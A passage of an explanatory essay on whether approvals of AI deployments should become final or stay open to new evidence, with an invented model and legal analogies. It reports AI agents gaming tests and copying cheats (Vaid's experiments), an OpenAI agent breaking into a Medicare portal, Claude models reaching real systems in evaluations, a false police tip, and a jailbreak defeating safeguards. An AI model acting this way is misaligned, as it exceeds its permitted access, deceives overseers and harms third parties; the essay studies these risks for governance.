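# Fixed review deadlines versus continuing duties to reopen AI deployment decisions

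## What does it mean for a deployment decision to be closed or open?

A deployment decision is a decision by a company or public authority to allow an AI system into use. Before it is made, someone tests what the system can do, tries to defeat its protections and judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Once the system is in use, people may learn something that the testers did not know. The law or the company's own policy determines whether anyone may or must then go back and change the decision. One approach closes the decision after a fixed period, while the other keeps it open to new evidence for as long as the system stays in use. Both approaches are much older than AI, and regulation usually mixes them.

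A deployment decision covers both whether to deploy a system and how. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual release, access for a limited group before the public, and hosted access, where users send requests to the developer's servers and never hold a copy of the model. It also includes internal deployment, where a developer uses a model only within the company. Outsiders know much less about internal deployment decisions, although companies often use the most advanced systems internally first.

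Usually the developer decides alone. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision under the company's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The board and a separate oversight trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has an internal Safety Advisory Group make recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

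A company that writes its own release rule can also change it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers have edited these frameworks over time, records one developer replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the consequence of a "high" risk finding. (The developer did disclose the change.)

Sometimes an outside certifier or a regulator has a say too. EU law provides for certificates for some high-risk systems, and a US executive order of June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up voluntary government access for up to 30 days before wider release, without authorising any mandatory licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further. That proposal would in time let regulators decide, on the strength of independent tests, whether a potentially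 high-risk frontier model may go out at all. (A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability.)

Few governments can do this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for risk mitigation, permission constraints and deployment control in about one-fifth of them. So in much of the world, companies probably decide whether to deploy without any public approval that could be closed or reopened.

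### Four clocks

Two people who disagree about whether an approval "runs out" may simply have different clocks in mind.

The review deadline is the date by which a reviewer must finish examining a system before release. Outside AI, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has a similar deadline. This group of government departments examines foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks, and its review period is 45 days, according to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Consolidated FAQs* (2021). When such a deadline passes, the reviewer must give an answer, but the deadline doesn't determine whether that answer can change later.

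Outsiders have a separate time limit called the challenge window, which is the period after a decision when a competitor, a user group or anyone else with standing may contest it. After the window ends, a court will dismiss an objection even if it has merit.

A permission may also carry an expiry date, as a driving licence does. It ends on that date even if nobody has proved that anything went wrong.

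Finally, deployment decisions differ in how long the developer has continuing duties, which are obligations to monitor, report, reassess or correct after release. In medicine, much of this is called postmarketing surveillance, the collection and study of evidence about a product after it is on sale. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems, which, according to *AI Application Operations* (2026), need a monitoring plan that continuously assesses performance, safety and compliance after deployment.

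Each of these can exist without the others. A 45-day review can lead to a permission with no end date, and that permission can come with reporting duties for as long as the product is on sale. A developer could also have to file monthly reports on a decision that nobody has the power to change, in which case the authority could do very little about what it learned.

### Final for whom?

Finality is the degree to which a decision can no longer be changed. Reopening means examining a past decision again, with the power to change it. Many reviews examine past decisions without that power. Anthropic promises to use its periodic risk reports to discuss certain decisions to deploy models internally, and whether they still appear reasonable in light of new information. That discussion counts as reopening only if the people who conduct it can also restrict the model or switch it off.

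The finality of a deployment decision can differ for the authority that made or approved it, the developer, and outsiders. Under German administrative law, for example, a competitor who misses the deadline for objecting to a permit loses the right to challenge it, but the authority may still withdraw a permit that it granted unlawfully, within limits that protect a holder who relied on it in good faith. For the developer, finality mostly means that it can no longer get a refusal or an unwelcome condition reconsidered. Finality seldom stops the developer from withdrawing its own product, though contracts may.

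Under the foreign-investment rules, a closed decision can be reopened only in specific circumstances. Once the Committee has told the parties in writing that it has concluded all action, the government may no longer block or unwind the deal, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Finality of actions under section 721*. The Treasury Department's *Procedures for notices* lists two exceptions. The first applies if a party gave the Committee false or misleading material information or omitted material information. The second applies if a party materially breached a condition of the approval, the agency monitoring that condition certified the breach, and the Committee found no other adequate remedy.

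Even then, an ordinary member of the Committee has only three years from the completion of the deal to start a new review. The chair can start one later, after consulting the other members. Four years after completion, the Justice Department therefore cannot start a new review on its own, but the chair still can if one of the two exceptions applies.

### Five designs and one invented system

To see the practical differences, suppose a company builds a frontier model called Heron and asks a regulator for permission to sell access to it from the company's own servers. The reviewers spend 45 days on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to find out what a model can do. They conclude that Heron is, at most, a useful assistant to people who already know how to attack computer systems. As a safeguard (a measure that limits harmful use or behaviour), the company adds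 a filter that blocks requests for help with breaking into computer systems, and the regulator grants permission.

Eight months later, an outside research team connects the unchanged model to a new set of software tools. With these tools and no human help, Heron finds previously unknown flaws in the control systems of water plants and power grids and writes working attacks on them. The filter does not prevent this because the team also has a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. No attacks have been carried out yet, and nobody lied to the regulator.

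OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because tools and elicitation techniques keep improving.

In the most closed design, the decision becomes final for everyone when a window ends, say after six months. Heron stays on sale. The regulator can ask the company for a better filter, and the company may well agree, since it has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, but it can also refuse. Any requirement would have to come from outside the approval, through new legislation, perhaps, or an emergency order, which is a temporary government order to restrict or suspend a system already in use or development. An emergency order is possible only if a law allows it. The benefit of this design is that a hospital or bank that built its software on Heron can count on the approval standing.

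The next design follows the foreign-investment rules, under which a decision stays closed unless the applicant misled the reviewer. The new danger is not itself a reason to reopen, so investigators have to ask what the company knew eight months ago. If it knew nothing, the approval stands. If an engineer had tried the same experiment before approval and seen it half work, and the company had left the result out of the file, the regulator could reopen the decision. A company that never ran the experiment has nothing to leave out, so on its own this design gives developers a mild reason not to look too hard, and a separate duty to test would have to correct for that. A condition in the original approval might also help. If the regulator had required the company to keep its filter effective, the jailbreak could perhaps count as a breach.

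Under a third design the decision is open on defined triggers. A trigger is an event, date or finding that obliges or permits someone to reopen a decision, and Heron's fate depends on what the drafters put on the list:

- If the list contains only serious incidents, the regulator must wait for the first attack.
- If it contains only substantial modifications (changes large enough that the law treats the system as needing a new assessment), the company has a good argument that nothing has happened. The model is the same and the new tools came from strangers.
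- If it contains a credible finding that the model has crossed a stated level of capability, the regulator can reopen as soon as it has checked the researchers' work.

Companies already record material that could be used for the last kind of list. The top tier on OpenAI's scale for cyber risk includes a model that, with tools, can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, which is close to what Heron has just done. OpenAI also records reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for deploying a model may no longer hold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a looser framework, under which the developer may update its safety cases and mitigations if post-market monitoring makes that necessary. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system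 is safe enough for a particular use.) The reviewers commended the provision but wanted more detail on what would make an update necessary. Applied to Heron, the provision would allow the company to act but would not require it to.

Some permissions expire on a set date unless the regulator renews them. In the pure version of this design, with a one-year term, the regulator can do nothing when the problem is discovered in month eight, and Heron stays on the market for four more months. In month twelve the company must make the case for its product again, with the water-plant result now part of the evidence, and the permission lapses if it fails to persuade the regulator. A six-month term would not have shortened the wait in this case, because the regulator would have renewed the permission in month six, two months before anyone knew of the problem. With a two-year term the wait would be sixteen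 months. If discoveries arrive at random, the average wait is half the term and the longest is nearly all of it.

If the decision can be reopened at any time, the regulator can act on the day it reads the researchers' report. It might suspend Heron, limit it to vetted customers or order a recall. A recall is a formal correction or removal of a product already in use, and for software it may be an update sent over the internet. Heron's customers know that the regulator could also have done any of this in month two, based on a rumour.

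However, a power to reopen a decision is different from a duty to do so, and an open decision can go unreviewed for years if nobody is responsible for reviewing it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which argues against treating validation as a one-time certificate, recommends naming in advance who can suspend use and how they will reconsider the records and decisions that the system has affected. That person also has to learn of problems, including those shown only in laboratory demonstrations that have hurt nobody, which are near misses at best. The World Internet Conference found stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only around a quarter of its 24 countries.

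Most real proposals combine these designs. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a digital certificate that carries an expiry date and, where needed, conditions such as a mandatory human veto. The authority can suspend or revoke it earlier when new information arises; his examples are a serious incident, a drift in the model's behaviour and a change in regulation. The certificate depends on five scores, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In the standard case the authority approves a deployment only if

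$$\min(R, A, E, C, T) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold for that country and field of use. Because the rule looks at the lowest score, strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Assuming that a higher risk score means a safer system (the rule makes little sense otherwise), the water-plant finding could push that one number below the line, and a reassessment in month eight would turn Heron's approval into a denial with the other four scores unchanged. A newly discovered ability is not among Saparning's examples of new information, though his wording is broad enough to include one.

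All of this assumes that Heron runs on the company's servers. If the company had released it as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it could not withdraw the copies people had downloaded. Those copies would keep working even if the regulator reopened the decision in month eight under the most open design available.

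## What can change after an AI system has been approved?

Heron, the invented model, had the same parameters in month eight as on the day the regulator approved it. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are set by training. Together with the input and some deliberate randomness, they determine the model's responses. But a company can change nearly everything else about a deployed system without changing its parameters: the instructions it gives the model, the tools it connects, the filters around it, the number of people who use it and the other AI systems it works alongside. A test covers one such arrangement. Much of the evidence that emerges after release comes from somebody trying a different arrangement, and some of it was already in records that nobody had read.

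### Better elicitation

A finished model can improve a good deal without retraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, reviewed techniques such as better prompting, tool use and programs that let a model try several answers and keep the best. It estimated that, for most of the techniques, a developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power in training to get the same improvement, and for some more than twenty times. These estimates are now mostly of historical interest because they came from published results on models that are long out of date.

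In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei and colleagues measured how much a hypothetical attacker could improve an AI agent at hacking exercises with eight hours on a single high-end AI chip. The agent's score rose by more than 40% relative to its starting point. The score is not very alarming, since the exercises were of the kind used to teach students. The small budget is more worrying, because almost anyone could afford it.

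The result of a capability test depends partly on how hard the testers tried, so OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on context, prompting, connected tools and downstream software.

### New tools and surroundings

With an internet connection, a model that could otherwise only describe a break-in may be able to carry one out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the cyber safeguards that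 Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The count alone doesn't show how much the missing safeguards and the internet connection each contributed, though the model could hardly have reached anyone without the connection.

Testers can also be wrong about the environment a model runs in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. A customer who connects an approved model to email, payments or a company database changes its environment just as much, and the original reviewers may never learn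 of it.

### Safeguards that fail

A filter may block every attack the reviewers try and still miss one they didn't think of. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two public trials of a filter system. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. In February 2025 the company put a revised version online for about a week. 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

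The trials aren't strictly comparable, since the company had revised the filter to refuse fewer harmless requests. Still, a regulator who had seen only the first result might reasonably have concluded that the safeguard was very strong. (A safeguard failure also preceded the US order of June 2026 that took Claude Fable 5 offline.)

### Use at scale

Some behaviour is too rare for any reviewer to see. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that a review of $n$ runs will turn it up at least once is

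$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations, a rate of roughly 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a review of 1,000 runs has about a 2% chance of catching the behaviour, and a reviewer who wants a 95% chance needs about 141,000 runs. In a service that handled ten million runs a day, the behaviour would occur about 200 times a day. These estimates assume that incidents are independent, which is doubtful because all four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of configuration error. They are only a guide to how quickly the number of runs a reviewer must check grows as events become rarer.

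Common behaviour is much easier to detect. At the UK institute's rate of 9 in 43, ten runs would miss the problem only about one time in ten.

### Many agents acting together

Reviewers often test AI agents (models that use tools and work through tasks with little human direction) one at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined what happens to reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check) when agents can see one another's work.

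In 17 preregistered experiments, agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited agents from tampering with the tests or writing special cases for test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass all the visible tests only by cheating, for example with code that recognised the faulty test and returned the incorrect answer needed to pass it. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round of a multi-round experiment. Most ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whose parameters never changed.

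When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether it had passed the automated check. Of the agents that saw in the file a cheat that had passed, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference between lone agents and teams came from their instructions rather than from working in a group. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence that only the teams had received, which said the automated check would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Lone agents who received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A reviewer could have found this part of the difference by testing a single agent with varied instructions.

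The effect of the shared file is harder to find that way, and catching the cheat did not eliminate the effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always labeled "rejected", also cheated. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance and the cheater had been penalized cut copying from 96% to 68%.

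Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Every agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Cheating reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but remained at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

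It is less clear how far the habit carries over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, even though the file for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

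Models also differed greatly. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The results are therefore strong evidence that an agent's clean record when working alone can be misleading, but they provide little evidence about how often cheating starts in ordinary commercial use.

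At least one hint comes from outside the laboratory. In mid-2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported that unauthorised message boards were central to the breach. If agents used those boards to pass methods to one another, testing any one agent alone would have missed the exchange.

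### Silent updates and systems that learn in use

Developers also change a model's parameters, usually by collecting feedback, training and testing a new version, and swapping it in. Outsiders know little about how often this happens, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out. A customer who sends the same request to the same product name on two days may reach two different models.

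Even an openly announced update can cause problems that the developer's tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. The company's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Whether an update of that size requires a new assessment depends on how the law defines a substantial modification.

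Reviewers can test each version of a system that is updated in discrete steps, but a system that learns in use has no fixed version to test because its parameters change as people use it. When a chatbot only remembers a user's name or looks something up in a document, its parameters stay the same, and someone can delete a stored note that causes problems. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that a model has learned.

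The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware before its release. After release, thousands of users who object to a refusal turn out to be legitimate security professionals or merely annoyed programmers. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody attacked it or decided on the change. It may also learn more about exploiting software from the security professionals. After six months, the original test report no longer describes the model in use.

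Continuous testing could make a system better at passing the tests without making it safer, because the tests would become part of what it learns from. The Oxford paper suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, retesting it automatically if it exceeds that limit, and logging what it has learned. It also suggests keeping the parts that carry safety behaviour separate from the parts that learn, though none of these ideas is fully developed.

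Their case rests on argument and invented examples, and they wrote in January 2026 that learning of this kind had not arrived at scale in frontier models, so it would be a mistake to design today's rules mainly around it. But Vaid's shared files illustrate that a group of agents with fixed parameters can also behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, because of what has accumulated in its records.

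### The state of monitoring

If evidence keeps arriving after release, someone has to collect it, and the methods for doing so are new. The fullest survey is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same categories.

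They begin with the weaknesses of tests before release. These mostly take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models can detect that they are under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. Monitoring is meant to fill the gap, and the survey divides it into six kinds:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
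- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Best practices and validated methods are only beginning to appear in this field. Companies share too little information about data, model components and incidents, and they have trouble scaling up their systems and hiring qualified staff. Rao and colleagues also list technical difficulties, including detecting gradual drift, keeping logs across distributed infrastructure and identifying deceptive behaviour. There are still open questions about how often to monitor and how to divide the work between automated tools and human reviewers.

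The survey collects what experts think is missing, but it does not measure what share of problems existing monitoring catches, which would be more useful for deciding how far to rely on a continuing duty. It also leaves open how often monitoring should happen. This is a practical problem because a law that requires continuous monitoring without specifying a frequency leaves a company free to decide that a brief monthly check is enough.

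### From event to notice

Two cases from 2026 show how long a developer can take to learn what its own systems have done.

In the first, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. (The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page gives 18 June, presumably because of the time difference.) OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

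Another four weeks passed before the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

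In a second, smaller case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On one page, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form late on 18 July claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip until then, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also reports. They found it in their records marked as spam, so no detective had acted on it.

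| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| Developer knew | by 12 August (at most 54 days later) | 28 September (72 days later) |
| Developer notified the agency | 10 September (83 days after the event) | 7 October (81 days after the event) |

Both agencies waited nearly twelve weeks, but for different reasons. Anthropic took a long time to find the tip and then nine days to report it. OpenAI had the breach on file for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and a legal deadline for reporting could have shortened that wait. A reporting deadline could have shortened the first 54 days only if it came with a duty to look.

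Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the police tip and several other cases, some involving US government websites, and concludes that they had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip, which went to a spam folder, but the delay would have been the same if it had reached a detective.

A search for past incidents can also miss some. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents, which dates from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling files for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

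### How much a longer review would have caught

For several of these problems, the length of the review hardly matters. The copying that Vaid measured is so common under the right conditions that a reviewer could find it in an afternoon if they thought to show the agent a teammate's accepted cheat. The same goes for the UK institute's result. A two-week review with a wider range of set-ups would probably catch both problems, which a six-month review that tests one agent at a time, with no tools, would miss.

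Extra time helps with elicitation and jailbreaks because testers can try more prompts and attacks, but they can only use techniques that exist at the time. In Heron's case, the new tools appeared after approval, and the reviewers would have had to wait eight months for them. Detecting very rare behaviour takes more runs than most reviewers could pay for. Even an unlimited review of the original model would reveal little about later updates or learning in use.

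The Medicare and Philadelphia cases fall outside the usual review. OpenAI's agent was an internal system without the public models' safeguards, and OpenAI says the access happened during internal training and evaluation, so no product release decision was involved. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025. Anthropic's instructions for the web-page task forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A longer review in 2025 could not have corrected instructions for a task the company ran in July 2026.

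The January incident is different because it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence was probably already in the developer's files when the company was deciding whether to release the model. A reviewer with the right to search those files might have found it, though the company's own staff, with full access, missed it on their first attempt.

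## Why close a decision when the review window ends?

Closing a decision about an AI system a few months after its release may make sense even though so much of the evidence arrives later. Lawmakers have set similar limits for patents, foreign takeovers and lawsuits against government agencies because people behave differently when they know that a decision may change. They invest less on the strength of it and go on arguing about it, and a developer may even stop looking for problems.

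### Reliance

A hospital that builds its record-keeping on Heron, the invented frontier model, spends money that it can't recover if the regulator later withdraws the model. The drug industry has made this argument about its own investments. In a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, dozens of biotech companies, executives and investors filed the *Brief of Pharmaceutical and Biotech Companies, Executives, and Investors as Amici Curiae* (2026). They put the average cost of developing a new drug at around $2 billion, and the share of drugs entering clinical trials that win approval at about 12%. They argue that investors accept those odds because they expect the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to judge drugs on scientific evidence, and that every approval would be less secure if courts could override the FDA. Some companies depend heavily on one drug. The Daily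 Signal reported from court filings that mifepristone is the only product of one manufacturer, Danco, and brings in most of the revenue of another, GenBioPro.

Those figures show how much money is at risk, but not how much investment would disappear if approvals became less secure. In its *Brief for the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America as Amicus Curiae* (2026), PhRMA, the trade association for the large drug companies, accepts that the FDA keeps reviewing a drug after approval and may change its label or conditions of use as evidence accumulates. It objects that a state asked a court to overrule the FDA without first taking its concerns to the agency. So companies that spend billions on a product can apparently accept a regulator that may revise its decisions.

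AI developers have a weaker claim than drug companies because their products don't last as long. Suppose a product would sell steadily for $T$ years, and each year there is a constant risk $h$ that the regulator will withdraw it. The share of its sales that the company can expect to keep is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-hT}}{hT}$$

If a product had a 5% chance each year of being taken off the market (an invented figure), a drug with twelve years of sales ahead of it would lose about 25% of its expected sales, while a model that its developer replaces after one year would lose about 2.5%. The hospital's software may outlast several models, but the hospital has to plan for changing models anyway, since developers retire old ones themselves.

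### Staff time and delay

Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and each old decision they reopen leaves them less time for new ones. Lawsuits also take time. Georgetown Law lists 76 major filings in one mifepristone appeal by the start of October 2026, and the FDA was defending at least one other case about the drug while trying to finish its own safety review.

But most of that work came from outsiders, and a regulator that controls its own agenda can turn down weak requests. Sometimes testers can make better use of a week by re-examining a model with a hundred million users than by examining an obscure one for the first time. Closing a decision also saves the staff no time if the system later causes an accident that they have to deal with.

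A separate worry is that officials without a deadline have good reason to delay, because people blame them for approving a dangerous system but hardly anyone notices a useful one that is still waiting. Until they decide, the company may have nothing to appeal. A review deadline solves this without making the decision final, though it may make the review worse. Finality may even slow things down, since an official who can never correct a mistake has more reason to refuse or to ask for more tests.

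### Rivals and officials

If anyone can contest Heron's approval at any time, a competitor can wait until the company has signed its largest customer and then file a complaint. Even if the complaint fails, the customer may leave while it is pending.

Officials can misuse an open decision as well. A regulator who can suspend a model at any time can ask its developer for favours that have nothing to do with safety. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) raises this worry about the 30 days of voluntary government access in the US executive order of June 2026. Press reports said officials had planned on 90 days and cut the period to calm the industry. The order doesn't specify what happens to the government's access after day 30 or how long "trusted partners" may have a model before everyone else, and the method for deciding which models it covers is classified. Just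 Security fears that the White House could use this vagueness to reward its allies. The article is based on the order's text and appeared shortly after the order was published, so it shows what officials could do rather than anything they had done.

A time limit is a crude remedy for this kind of abuse because it also stops an honest official who has the water-plant finding from reopening the decision. Published grounds, written reasons and quick access to a judge would do more to prevent abuse. An official can also play favourites during the first review, however short it is.

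### Looking less hard

A developer that could lose its approval over a bad test result has a reason not to run the test. Closing the decision removes that reason, so Heron's developer could experiment freely after month six.

After the window closed, a company would also have less reason to run tests, since the results could no longer affect its approval. Before it closed, the incentive would be worse than under an open design, because a company that thought of an experiment in month four that might produce worrying results would do well to wait until month seven, when the window had closed. Requiring companies to test, and treating them leniently if they promptly report what they find, seems better than making the approval final.

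Regulators can create gaps in the evidence too. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana and Texas, criticised the FDA for relaxing a rule on mifepristone and then relying on the resulting lack of data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louisiana v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. PhRMA replied that the judges had misunderstood the reporting system, in which manufacturers must still pass on any reports of harm they receive. Either way, an absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety unless somebody had a duty to look for harm.

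### Patents, mergers and foreign investment

Patent law sets a deadline for some challenges and allows others later. For nine months after the European Patent Office grants a patent, anyone may file an opposition there without showing that the patent harms them. After that, a challenger normally has to go to court, which costs far more but remains possible for as long as the patent lasts. The United States patent office also accepts challenges on nearly any ground for nine months. After that, it accepts only challenges based on earlier patents and printed publications.

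Under a similar rule for Heron, the research team that made its discovery in month eight would have had a few weeks left to file. But the comparison is limited, because a company sued over a bad patent can defend itself by challenging the patent, while the people who depend on a water plant may hear about Heron only after an attack.

US merger law sets a waiting period for large deals but preserves the government's right to sue after it ends. The parties notify the two federal competition agencies and wait, usually for 30 days, or longer if an agency demands more documents, before they may complete the deal. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in December 2020 to undo both purchases. It lost at trial in November 2025. The judge took account of what had changed in the meantime and found that the agency hadn't proved that the company,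 by then called Meta, still held a monopoly.

Companies still merge under this rule, so businesses can evidently cope without formal finality, at least when the authorities seldom use their power to reopen decisions. Mergers also gain some finality in practice, because separating two companies after eight years of shared staff and software is expensive, and a court will want a strong case before ordering it.

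Foreign-investment review comes closest to making a decision final, because there are only two narrow grounds for reopening a deal that the Committee on Foreign Investment has cleared. Most of the parties who file do so voluntarily, and protection from reopening is the main benefit they get. A buyer who doesn't file risks having to sell later. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr in two steps, in 2016 and 2018, without asking for clearance, and in 2019 the Committee got it to agree to sell the app.

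A regulator could offer AI developers the same bargain, finality in exchange for full disclosure, but it would get less in return. In a 45-day acquisition review, investigators can learn a good deal about the buyer and what the target company owns. A review of Heron can't establish what it will do with tools that nobody has built yet, and the developer can't disclose this either.

### Six years from when?

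People generally have six years to sue a US government agency over one of its decisions. Until recently, most appeals courts counted the six years for a general challenge to a regulation from when the agency issued it, so a regulation eventually became safe from such challenges.

The Supreme Court changed this in *Corner Post* (2024). Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, wanted to challenge a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. Under the usual count, the six-year deadline had passed before the truck stop opened. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the six years start when the agency's action injures the plaintiff. Each plaintiff still has a deadline, but a newly injured plaintiff can now sue however old the rule is.

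If a US agency approved Heron in 2026 and the general six-year rule applied, a rival founded in 2033 could sue over the approval, provided it could show that the approval harmed it. Congress can prevent this. Some statutes start the time limit on the date of the decision and allow as little as 60 days to sue, and *Corner Post* did not change those limits. An AI law meant to close the challenge window for everybody has to state that the time runs from the decision.

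### The mifepristone cases

The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000, loosened the conditions for its use in 2016, and in 2023 dropped the requirement to dispense it in person. Opponents have challenged all three decisions, and the courts have treated the late challenges very differently.

A group of doctors sued in 2022, and the Fifth Circuit held that they were too late to challenge the FDA's 2000 approval of mifepristone because the agency had not re-evaluated it in any later decision. An early order in the case left the approval in force but suspended the changes the FDA had made since 2016, as Citeline's *Fifth Circuit Mifepristone Ruling May Temporarily Halt Pharmacy Dispensing, Generic Approval* reported. The Supreme Court kept those changes in effect during the appeals, and in 2024 it threw out the whole case because the doctors had not shown that the FDA's actions injured them.

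Florida and Texas tried again in December 2025, with claims going back to 2000. The FDA and the manufacturers argued that the claims about the approval, the 2016 changes and a generic version approved in 2019 had come too late. Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas disagreed at the end of August 2026 and gave two reasons in the court's *Opinion & Order* (2026).

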